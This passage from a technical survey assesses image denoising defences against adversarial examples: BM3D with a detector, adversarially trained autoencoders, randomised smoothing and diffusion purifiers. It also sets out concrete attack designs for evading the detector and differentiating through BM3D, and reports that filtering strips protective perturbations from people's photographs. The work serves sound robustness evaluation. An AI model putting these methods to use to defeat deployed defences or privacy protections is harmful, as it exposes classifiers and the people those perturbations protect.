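In the 2021 test, Kherchouche and colleagues combined BM3D with two learned parts. A detector decides whether a picture looks attacked, and a small neural network chooses how strongly BM3D should filter the pictures that do. All other pictures go straight to the classifier. If D(x) is the detector's score and τ is its cut-off, the system computes

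F(x) = f(x) if D(x) ≤ τ, and F(x) = f(g(x)) otherwise

The detector uses natural scene statistics, which are numerical regularities of ordinary photographs. For each pixel it subtracts the local average μ and divides by the local standard deviation s, both measured over a 7×7 window:

x̂(i) = (x(i) − μ(i)) / (s(i) + c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero. In a clean photograph, the histogram of these normalised values is close to a bell curve, and attacks distort it. The detector describes this histogram with two numbers. It also multiplies each normalised value by its neighbour in each of four directions, and describes the histogram of each set of products with four numbers. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, then uses these 18 numbers to label the picture clean or attacked. Kherchouche and colleagues trained it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked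 pictures for each dataset.

The second learned part predicts BM3D's threshold. To make its training labels, Kherchouche and colleagues took these steps:

1. They attacked clean pictures with PGD at several perturbation budgets.
2. They ran BM3D on each attacked picture with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125.
3. They discarded the results that the classifier still got wrong.
4. From the rest, they kept the result most similar to the clean original, measured by SSIM, a score that compares local structure. The threshold that produced it became the label.

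Colour pictures need three thresholds, one per channel. The network learned from 10,000 attacked pictures per dataset.

Kherchouche and colleagues describe the defence as suitable for any classifier, but the third step depends on a particular classifier's predictions, so a different classifier might need different thresholds. The labels also come only from PGD attacks.

### The published results

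The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (just under 8/255) on the colour datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. The black-box and grey-box attacks used 100 steps, and the white-box attacks used 1,000. The last column shows the accuracy of adversarial training under white-box attack.

| Dataset | Classifier alone, no attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box, with BPDA | Adversarial training |
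|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 69.6% | 46.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 69.2% | 68.9% | 68.5% | 34.8% | 22.1% |

The black-box attackers computed their adversarial images on substitute networks, and the grey-box attackers didn't know about the defence. The defence preserved almost all of the classifier's accuracy against both. JPEG compression did far worse in the ImageNet tests by Niu and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because the datasets and classifiers differed.

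Part of the BM3D defence's success may come from training its detector and threshold network on PGD attacks. The defence did less well against other kinds of attack. In the grey-box test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.4% under FGSM and 75.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of 50, although that attack can also make larger changes to the image. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence only with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness.

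The detector wrongly flagged only 1.9% of clean pictures on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. BM3D then filters the flagged pictures, and the classifier may still label them correctly, so accuracy on clean pictures falls by at most these percentages.

### Was the white-box attack strong enough?

The white-box attack was PGD with the simplest form of BPDA, which uses the identity function as a stand-in for BM3D. It halved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

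Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons even though adversarial examples still exist. The table compares some of these signs with the published results. The last column is an inference from those results, because nobody has rerun the attack.

| Sign of a weak attack | Published result for the BM3D defence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | White-box PGD did more damage than black-box PGD | No sign of weakness |
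| One-step attacks beat iterated attacks | FGSM did more damage than PGD in the black-box and grey-box tests | Unclear, because these attacks ignored the filter |
| A larger budget doesn't help | Accuracy held up as the budget grew | Attack too weak |
| Accuracy stays high at a very large budget | Above 86% on MNIST at ε = 0.5 | Attack too weak |

The effect of adding steps is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 71.2% after seven steps to 69.6% after 1,000. A good attack also levels off once it has converged, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that it does. But BPDA usually needs extra steps, so it is odd that seven were almost enough, and the attack may have become stuck.

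The MNIST result at ε = 0.5 is decisive. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, as Carlini and colleagues point out. The detector, the threshold network and BM3D make no random choices, so the system always gives that square the same label. True robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore can't exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the test set.

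Kherchouche and colleagues report more than 86% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps and present this as evidence of robustness. But for at least 75 of every 100 digits, the attack failed to find an adversarial example that existed within the budget.

This doesn't prove that accuracy is low at the smaller budgets in the main results. A perturbation of ε = 0.03 is too small to turn an image into a grey square, and the defence may have some real robustness there. But the attack used the same stand-in for BM3D throughout. It missed so many adversarial examples on MNIST that its CIFAR-10 results give little reason to think that few exist there.

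The stand-in, the identity function, is a likely cause of the failure. It resembles a light filter, but the threshold network can trigger heavy filtering when the perturbation is large. The attack may then use much of its perturbation budget on patterns that BM3D removes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable. The detector makes this problem worse because it switches abruptly between filtering a picture and leaving it alone.

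### Two misleading comparisons

On CIFAR-10, the BM3D defence scored almost 23 points higher than adversarial training. Such a large lead may be a reason for suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of another defence, a group of networks trained to disagree about wrong labels, because it had scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a strong adversarially trained network. They attacked it at a lower budget, where its reported accuracy was 48%. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding a second kind of attack brought it to 0%.

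The BM3D defence also outscored ME-Net, which randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the picture. Kherchouche and colleagues list ME-Net at 55.1% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps. But Tramèr and colleagues had already used BPDA alone to reduce ME-Net's accuracy to 50% with adversarial training and 35% without it. When they averaged the gradient over ME-Net's random choices as well, these figures fell to 32% and 15%. Kherchouche and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack would lower ME-Net's score, but their table uses the older figure. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defence with the lowest accuracy anyone has found for the old one.

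### The detector is another target

An attacker can beat this defence in two ways. They can make a picture that still fools the classifier after BM3D has filtered it, or they can evade the detector so that the picture reaches the classifier unfiltered.

Kherchouche and colleagues report that the detector caught every FGSM and PGD attack, and every Carlini-Wagner attack except 2% of those on Tiny-ImageNet. They call this a white-box setting, but they describe replacing only the denoiser with the identity function, and their attack has no term for evading the detector.

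Evasion looks feasible because the detector reduces a picture to 18 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. An attacker only has to keep those 18 numbers in the normal range while changing the label. Most of the calculation is also smooth, so the attacker can use gradients to guide the search. However, the normalisation makes even faint changes stand out in flat areas, where the local standard deviation is small. The attacker would probably have to put most of the perturbation in textured areas, which may be harder on MNIST because its digits have large flat backgrounds.

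Tramèr and colleagues broke two defences that raise a similar problem. One had a separate detector for each label, and a picture only had to pass the detector for the label the classifier gave it. Its inventors' attack was inefficient because it tried to pass any wrong label's detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label, fooled the classifier into returning it, and then worked only on passing that label's detector. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean pictures, their attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

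The other defence rejected pictures whose predictions were too fragile or too secure. Tramèr and colleagues made a strongly misclassified picture and searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%. An attacker could try the same search on the BM3D defence, for a point that the detector accepts but the classifier gets wrong.

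### Images made to fool another denoiser

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, attacked denoisers that were not paired with a classifier. To photographs that already contained Gaussian noise with σ = 25, they added a perturbation of at most 0.012, about 3 grey levels, chosen to make the denoiser's output as different as possible from the clean photograph.

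Five steps of this attack on DnCNN, a well-known neural denoiser, lowered its PSNR by an average of 0.8 dB on twelve photographs. The same attacked pictures lowered the PSNR of another denoiser, DPIR, by 0.9 dB. On the two pictures shown for BM3D, its PSNR changed by only 0.06 and 0.22 dB. The larger change means the typical pixel error rose by about 2.6%.

Ning and colleagues suggest that this resistance explains why many defences use classical filters to clean pictures. But the experiment tested only attacks transferred from DnCNN, whose gradient contains no information about BM3D's threshold or block matching. An attack on BM3D itself would try to push coefficients across that threshold or change which blocks it matches.

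Another result from the same paper shows why failed transfer is weak evidence. Pictures made to fool DnCNN-B, a version of DnCNN that works without being given the noise level, had almost no effect on the denoiser FFDNet, whose average PSNR went from 29.66 to 29.73 dB. But when Ning and colleagues attacked FFDNet directly, using colour pictures and a larger budget, its PSNR fell from 31.06 to 30.13 dB.

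Nor does a stable PSNR mean that a classifier would give the right label, as Liao and colleagues' experiments with denoisers showed.

### Differentiable versions of BM3D

A proper attack on BM3D needs a better gradient than the identity function provides. One option is to freeze the filter's choices for the current picture, including its groups, its surviving coefficients and its averaging weights. The first pass is then linear:

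û = W⁻¹Sx, where S = Σ_P w_P · R_Pᵀ Tᵀ M_P T R_P

R_P cuts out the blocks of group P, and T is the 3-D transform. M_P keeps the surviving coefficients and deletes the others, and R_Pᵀ puts the blocks back in place. W is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight at each pixel. If T is orthonormal, S is symmetric, and the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = S W⁻¹ ∇_z L, with z = û

The attacker divides the classifier's gradient by the total weight at each pixel, then filters it using the same groups that BM3D formed on the picture and the same coefficients it kept. This removes patterns that the filter would delete, so the attack can concentrate on those that get through. The second pass is also linear if the attacker holds its shrinkage factors fixed.

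The frozen gradient still can't show that a slightly larger change would push a coefficient over the threshold. A smooth version of the threshold can:

γ(c) ≈ c · s( (|c| − λσ) / t )

Here s is the sigmoid function and t controls how gradual the transition is. For a coefficient of 8.06 and a threshold of 8.1, hard thresholding gives a slope of 0, while the smooth version with t = 0.5 gives about 4.5. The attack can use this nonzero slope to find that increasing the coefficient would help.

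The smooth version also has a gradient with respect to the threshold. An attacker could use this gradient to fool the network that predicts the threshold in Kherchouche and colleagues' defence. If the network predicts a value near zero, BM3D leaves most of the perturbation in the picture.

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate BM3D. *Block-Matching Convolutional Neural Network for Image Denoising* (2017) keeps the block matching but uses a convolutional network to denoise the groups of matched blocks. It argues that BM3D's thresholding and Wiener filtering are special cases of the functions such a network can compute. The trainable BM3D of Basim and colleagues has a similar design, and on medical scans it outperformed both ordinary BM3D and the same kind of network alone.

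An attacker would have to retrain either network on BM3D's own outputs, because a stand-in for the filter should also copy its mistakes. In both designs, gradients also don't pass through the choice of blocks. Basim and colleagues suggest making the matching criteria trainable in future work, which might help.

### What an adequate test would involve

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest attack on the whole system and adding complexity only when it fails. For the BM3D defence, a tester could first switch off the detector and fix the threshold at a low value. The attack should then succeed almost every time, because the filter barely changes the image. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault. Once the attack works, the tester can raise the threshold and restore the other parts one at a time.

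The full attack needs a loss for each way of beating the defence:

- **Fool the classifier after filtering:** maximise L(f(g(x′)), y), using one of the differentiable versions of BM3D for the gradient.
- **Evade the detector:** maximise L(f(x′), y) − d · max(D(x′) − τ, 0), where d sets the importance of passing the detector.

The defence fails on a picture if either attack succeeds. The second loss can rise while the detector still flags the picture. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, meaning that a higher value doesn't always bring the attack closer to success. To handle this, the tester can search for a suitable d or, as in the attack on the label detectors, fool the classifier first and then try to fool the detector.

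Query attacks would provide an independent check on the published white-box scores, which would be too high if these attacks found adversarial examples that BPDA had missed. The black-box attacks in the 2021 test don't provide this check because they relied on transfer from substitute networks. BM3D makes no random choices, unlike ME-Net and other randomised defences, against which query attacks often do badly. Carlini and colleagues note that a query attack may need more than 100,000 queries, which would be slow with BM3D but feasible for a sample of small pictures.

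The tester should also repeat the attack with larger and larger budgets until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least ten random starting points and doubling the number of steps to confirm that the attack has converged.

Testing BM3D on larger pictures would be more informative. The filter usually searches a 39×39 window for matching blocks, but CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and MNIST digits 28. It works best on pictures with many similar blocks, and these small pictures contain few separate ones. BM3D might do better on full-size photographs against attackers who are unaware of the defence, but an adaptive attacker would also have more repeated blocks in which to hide a coordinated pattern.

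### Work since 2025

Researchers don't appear to have published a new BM3D defence in 2025 or 2026, but work on other hand-designed filters continues. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) pairs the edge-preserving bilateral filter with random noise and argues that the two have different weaknesses. A filter can't fully remove a perturbation that lies close to the data manifold, but if these adversarial examples are scattered, a little random noise will usually move the image away from them. Noise works poorly where adversarial examples fill a broad region, but the filter can help if that region is far from the manifold. The same argument could apply to BM3D combined with noise, but that combination would need its own adaptive test.

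Kherchouche and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can re-evaluate the defence without rebuilding it. AI systems may eventually do some of this work, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether they can break published defences on their own. It lists cleaning the input among the three most common approaches to defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because people have to design each adaptive attack by hand. They were writing about tools that run a fixed set of attacks, but an AI system could in principle read a defence's code and design an attack for it.

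## Can a denoiser hold against an attacker who knows it?

A denoiser can be part of a system that withstands a fully informed attacker, but in the best-supported cases most of the robustness comes from training on attacks or from a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Diffusion models, which are much stronger denoisers than early autoencoders, also give some protection, though estimates of how much have fallen as attacks have improved. Filters have an advantage when the attacker fixes the perturbation before the defender chooses the filter.

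### Training an autoencoder on attacks against itself

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders and Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser learned from attacks on the classifier alone. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead attacked the autoencoder and classifier together and recomputed the attacks throughout training. They kept the classifier f fixed and adjusted only the autoencoder g, to minimise

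E[ max L(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g(x), x) ]

The maximum is over every δ within the budget, and PGD approximates it. D measures how much g changes a clean picture, and λ sets the weight of that term. The table gives accuracy when the attacker knows both parts. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Guided denoiser | Autoencoder trained on attacks | Classifier trained on attacks |
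|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 89.2% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 22.6% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.4% | 9.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |

The new autoencoder did far better than the guided denoiser under the same attacks, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 26 points. The PGD score also somewhat overstates robustness, because the attack took only ten steps, as in training. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about four points when the attack was extended from seven steps to twenty.

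The Carlini-Wagner results, 82.7% on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10, are harder to interpret because this attack has no limit on how much it can change an image. A long enough search should always succeed, even if it has to turn the digit into a different one, so the MNIST score suggests that the search stopped too early.

This autoencoder may no longer count as a denoiser. On MNIST, where λ was 0, training rewarded it for producing any picture that the classifier labelled correctly, whether or not it looked clean. Since f(g(x)) is a single network, the method is adversarial training with the later layers frozen. That would explain why its scores are close to those of an adversarially trained classifier.

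A defender can still reuse the autoencoder with other classifiers, which was part of its original appeal. Li and colleagues put the MNIST autoencoder in front of four classifiers it had not trained with. Under white-box PGD, three convolutional networks scored 88% to 91%, and a network without convolutional layers scored 71.8%. Training the autoencoder with three convolutional classifiers at once raised that last score to 85.4%. Adversarial training typically takes 10 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, so doing it once and reusing the autoencoder could save a lot of computation. But they didn't test reuse on CIFAR-10, where it would be harder.

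### Denoising inside the classifier

A classifier can amplify a faint perturbation from layer to layer, so *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) puts denoisers inside the classifier. The best version applies non-local means to the network's features, the intermediate outputs of its layers, instead of to pixels. In each denoising block, a small learned layer processes the averaged features, and the block adds the result to its original input to preserve detail that averaging alone would blur. The whole block is differentiable, so an attacker can use ordinary gradients.

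Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with and without four of these blocks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels and aimed for a random wrong label.

| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With four denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |

Denoising added about three points, and adversarial training accounts for most of the rest. The gain does seem to come from denoising. Blocks that kept the learned layer but did no averaging performed worse than every type of denoising block, including those with simple mean and median filters. Adding four ordinary network blocks also helped less than denoising.

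Averaging alone wasn't enough, though. Removing the learned layer cut accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%. Without the connection that adds back the original input, the network failed to train. The method also took a lot of compute, as adversarially training the ResNet-152 required about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors even without the blocks.

The same experiments included a harder black-box test of the guided denoiser that had won the 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues used that competition's five best attacks with a budget of 32 grey levels, twice the largest in the denoiser's training data. A picture counted as correct only if the system classified it correctly under all five attacks. The guided denoiser scored 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two attacks most effective against it. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, and 46.4% with four denoising blocks.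 This scoring rule is strict, but the attackers had no access to the defences, so the result supports Athalye and Carlini's doubts about the guided denoiser's black-box security.

### Adding noise on purpose

All these scores come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. In the ideal version, with unlimited copies, the system returns

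F(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture to change this answer. If the top label's probability is at least p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a Gaussian distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. For p = 0.9 the radius is only 0.32.

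The proof looks for the classifier that would help the attacker most, given p. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, with the right label on one side and a wrong one on the other. Since noisy copies of x fall on the correct side with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the picture towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the probability of the right label to

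Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This probability stays above one half when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier with the same p does worse, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

### Where the denoiser comes in

The weak point is p, because at σ = 0.25 the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels, and a classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on such noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their classifiers on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, so that the system takes a vote over the outputs of f(g(x + η)).

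Here the denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, rather than a perturbation chosen by an attacker, as in an ordinary denoising defence. The added noise is Gaussian, independent at every pixel and of known strength, which is what BM3D assumes and what many denoising autoencoders are trained on. The guarantee holds even if the adversarial perturbation passes through the filter untouched, like the coordinated patterns that survive BM3D's threshold.

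The table gives certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. The middle columns differ in whether the defender could use the protected classifier's gradients to train the denoiser.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, without the classifier's gradients | Denoiser, with the classifier's gradients | Classifier retrained on noisy pictures |
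|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% |

The denoiser makes a large difference here, unlike in feature denoising. Without it, the guarantee for an ordinary classifier is nearly worthless. But retraining the classifier still worked better than adding the denoiser, especially on ImageNet.

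As with the guided denoiser, training that used the label gave the best results. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reduce pixel error and others to make the classifier give the denoised picture the same label as the clean one. Denoisers trained on labels left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced more certificates. The team also certified predictions from four commercial image-recognition services without access to their internal workings, testing 100 pictures with 100 noisy copies of each.

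### Could BM3D do this?

The theorem covers any function, deterministic or random, so it would apply to BM3D. It uses only the system's output labels and requires no gradients, so BM3D's hard thresholds and block matching don't matter. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who finds a perfect gradient.

Salman and colleagues used two neural denoisers, DnCNN and MemNet, but not BM3D. BM3D's performance would depend on how often the classifier recognises the pictures it has denoised. It would probably certify fewer pictures than a good neural denoiser, because it already leaves many visible artefacts at half this noise level.

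The running cost is a bigger obstacle. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all n copies in the second batch receive the same label, the bound is only

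p = 0.001^(1/n)

At σ = 0.25, this limits the certified radius to 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. Certifying the radius of 0.58 in the example above takes at least 688 copies, all with the same label.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with a neural network and no denoiser took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. If BM3D took one second per picture, 1,000 runs would take about 17 minutes and 100,000 about 28 hours. The runs are independent, so a defender could spread them over many processors, but the total computation would stay the same.

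Returning a label without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but the system returned no label 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can push a picture towards a tie so that the system returns no label, even when the perturbation is within the certified radius.

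### How much a certificate covers

A certified radius of 0.58 covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. It doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a budget of 4/255 per value allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. That is larger than the radius of 0.95 that randomized smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25 when all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label.

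More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. With σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 3, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. They note that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which partly offsets the problem. Other kinds of noise give guarantees in other norms, and Salman and colleagues note that a defender could train the denoiser on that noise instead.

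A certificate also guarantees only that the label will not change within the radius, so the label itself may be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for this by using labelled test pictures, but a user with a new picture can't check whether the predicted label is correct.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) describes how denoising autoencoders led to diffusion models through the link between denoising and the score, given by Tweedie's formula. A diffusion model learns to denoise at many noise levels and can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

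This makes diffusion models natural denoisers for randomised smoothing, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used one in this way without retraining it. The main adjustment is a change of scale. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out, the model expects an input of the form

xₜ = √αₜ · (x + η), where η has variance (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

The number αₜ shrinks as the step number t grows. The defender picks the step at which the variance equals σ², so αₜ ≈ 0.94 for σ = 0.25. The model then estimates the clean picture in a single pass. Removing the noise in many small steps would be slower, and according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), errors would accumulate and leave the result further from the clean picture.

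*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the 2022 method had the best certified robustness on ImageNet at the time. A better denoiser improves the guarantee by raising the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly.

### Purification without a vote

DiffPure and its successors use diffusion models for adversarial purification, which classifies the denoised picture without taking a vote over thousands of copies. This method provides no certificate, so the evidence for their robustness comes entirely from testing them against attacks.

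These attacks are difficult to run well because the gradient has to pass through a long chain of network calls and the random noise changes on every run. Researchers have used BPDA with expectation over transformation, or PGD with gradients from a version of the denoising process that needs less compute. The table collects DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, report DiffPure's scores alongside those of their own defence, and Hoang and colleagues quote theirs from the paper on ADBM, a rival purifier.

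| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over random runs | 81.5% | Pei and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 71.0% | Dai and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 63.6% | Pei and colleagues |
| PGD, averaged over random runs | 56.8% | Pei and colleagues |
| PGD, averaged over random runs | 46.8% | Dai and colleagues |
| 200 steps, 20 random runs per step | 42.2% | Hoang and colleagues |

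The robustness estimate depends heavily on the attack. BPDA probably gives the highest score because the identity function approximates a diffusion denoiser poorly, as the 2026 response maps suggested. Newer purifiers show the same pattern. Pei and colleagues report 89.1% for their method under BPDA and 59.4% under PGD.

In Pei and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers by two to four points more than PGD did, as expected from a stronger test. But it lowered accuracy less than PGD did for every purifier with both scores, and the gap was 18 points for their own method. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples that PGD found, and a better attack might find more than PGD did. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that computing the gradients quickly and accurately is still a problem for their method and earlier ones.

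PGD also changes the ranking on CIFAR-10. With the same classifier design, three adversarially trained networks scored 65% to 66%, ahead of every purifier, although the purifiers had looked better under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the purifiers kept their lead. Pei and colleagues' method scored 59.8% under PGD, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. The difficulty with gradients and the small sample of 512 test images make that lead uncertain.

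### What if the attacker knows the random numbers?

Part of a diffusion purifier's resistance comes from the attacker not knowing which noise it will add. Hoang and colleagues quote tests on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker knew every random number in advance. With two standard diffusion purifiers, accuracy fell from above 85% on clean images to 16.8% and 5.0% under attack at 8/255. The best of four versions reached 39.2%.

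This attacker may be too strong, because a defender can draw fresh random numbers for every picture, and Kerckhoffs' principle allows secrets that are this easy to replace. Hoang and colleagues say that the setting may be less practical. The low scores don't measure the accuracy of the randomised system in normal use, but they show that, for most pictures, adversarial examples within the budget still exist against a single run of the purifier. The protection comes largely from unpredictability, and an attacker who can submit a picture repeatedly gets many chances at a favourable draw.

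PurSAMERE tries to do without this unpredictability. It searches near the input for a picture that the diffusion model can reconstruct well after adding noise. For each candidate x, it minimises

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E[ ‖x − g(x + η)‖² ]

where g is the denoiser and η is Gaussian noise. The error tends to be small at local peaks in the density of natural pictures, where Hoang and colleagues expect classifiers to be more reliable. The search also favours places where R stays low in every nearby direction, because an isolated dip may be an error in the model. The random numbers are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

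| Largest ℓ2 change the purifier may make | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

The 69.1% is well above the 39.2% for the best of the other purifiers, but the test used BPDA with only the identity function as an approximation of the purifier. A purifier change with an ℓ2 norm of 3, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about 14 grey levels, while the attacker may move each by only 8. The identity is therefore a doubtful approximation, and it gets worse as the purifier makes larger changes. That could explain part of the rise from 48.2% to 69.1%. Using 200 steps instead of 20 barely changed the result, but more steps can't correct a misleading gradient. A convincing test would differentiate through the search or train a network to imitate it.

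Dai and colleagues blur the picture with a simple averaging filter before a diffusion model restores its detail, and they report 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. However, their attack used gradients only from the diffusion model, because the filter's code blocks gradients. An averaging filter has a simple exact gradient, so an attacker could easily include it. The 80.9% therefore doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who knows the whole system.

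In their timings, DiffPure took 0.6 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 picture and 13.3 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture, while their own method took 0.07 seconds on CIFAR-10. At 13.3 seconds per run, a certificate based on 100,000 copies would take about 15 days, so certification needs the single-pass version.

### When the perturbation comes first

In all these tests, the defender chooses the denoiser and the attacker responds. Some uses of adversarial perturbations reverse this order. DreamBooth teaches an image generator to depict a particular person from a few photographs. To prevent this, several tools add an adversarial perturbation to a person's photographs before they are published, so that a generator trained on them fails to learn the face. Anyone who wants to misuse the photographs can then filter them before training.

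*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these tools and found that none gave reliable protection after filtering. Simple filters without machine learning undid much of the effect, and diffusion purifiers generally brought the results closest to those from unprotected photographs. One tool concentrated its perturbation in fine detail, which made the perturbation harder to remove, but the tool gave little protection even before filtering. The detailed measurements cover only two people, so they are better evidence that the protection can fail than of how often it fails.

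These results don't conflict with the failure of simple filters as defences. Let H(g, δ) be the harm that a perturbation δ does to someone using the filter g. The perturbation's designer wants H to be large and the filter's user wants it to be small. For any set of filters and perturbations,

max over δ of [ min over g of H(g, δ) ] ≤ min over g of [ max over δ of H(g, δ) ]

On the left, the designer commits to δ and the user then picks the best filter for it, as with a published photograph. On the right, the user commits to g and the designer then picks the worst perturbation for it, as with a classifier whose denoiser is known. Going second is never a disadvantage and is often a large advantage.

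Someone who filters a published photograph can also try several filters and keep the best result, while the person in it can't recall copies that others have saved. A designer could optimise the perturbation against many likely filters at once, much as expectation over transformation averages over random choices. But one small perturbation would have to survive all of those filters and any invented later.
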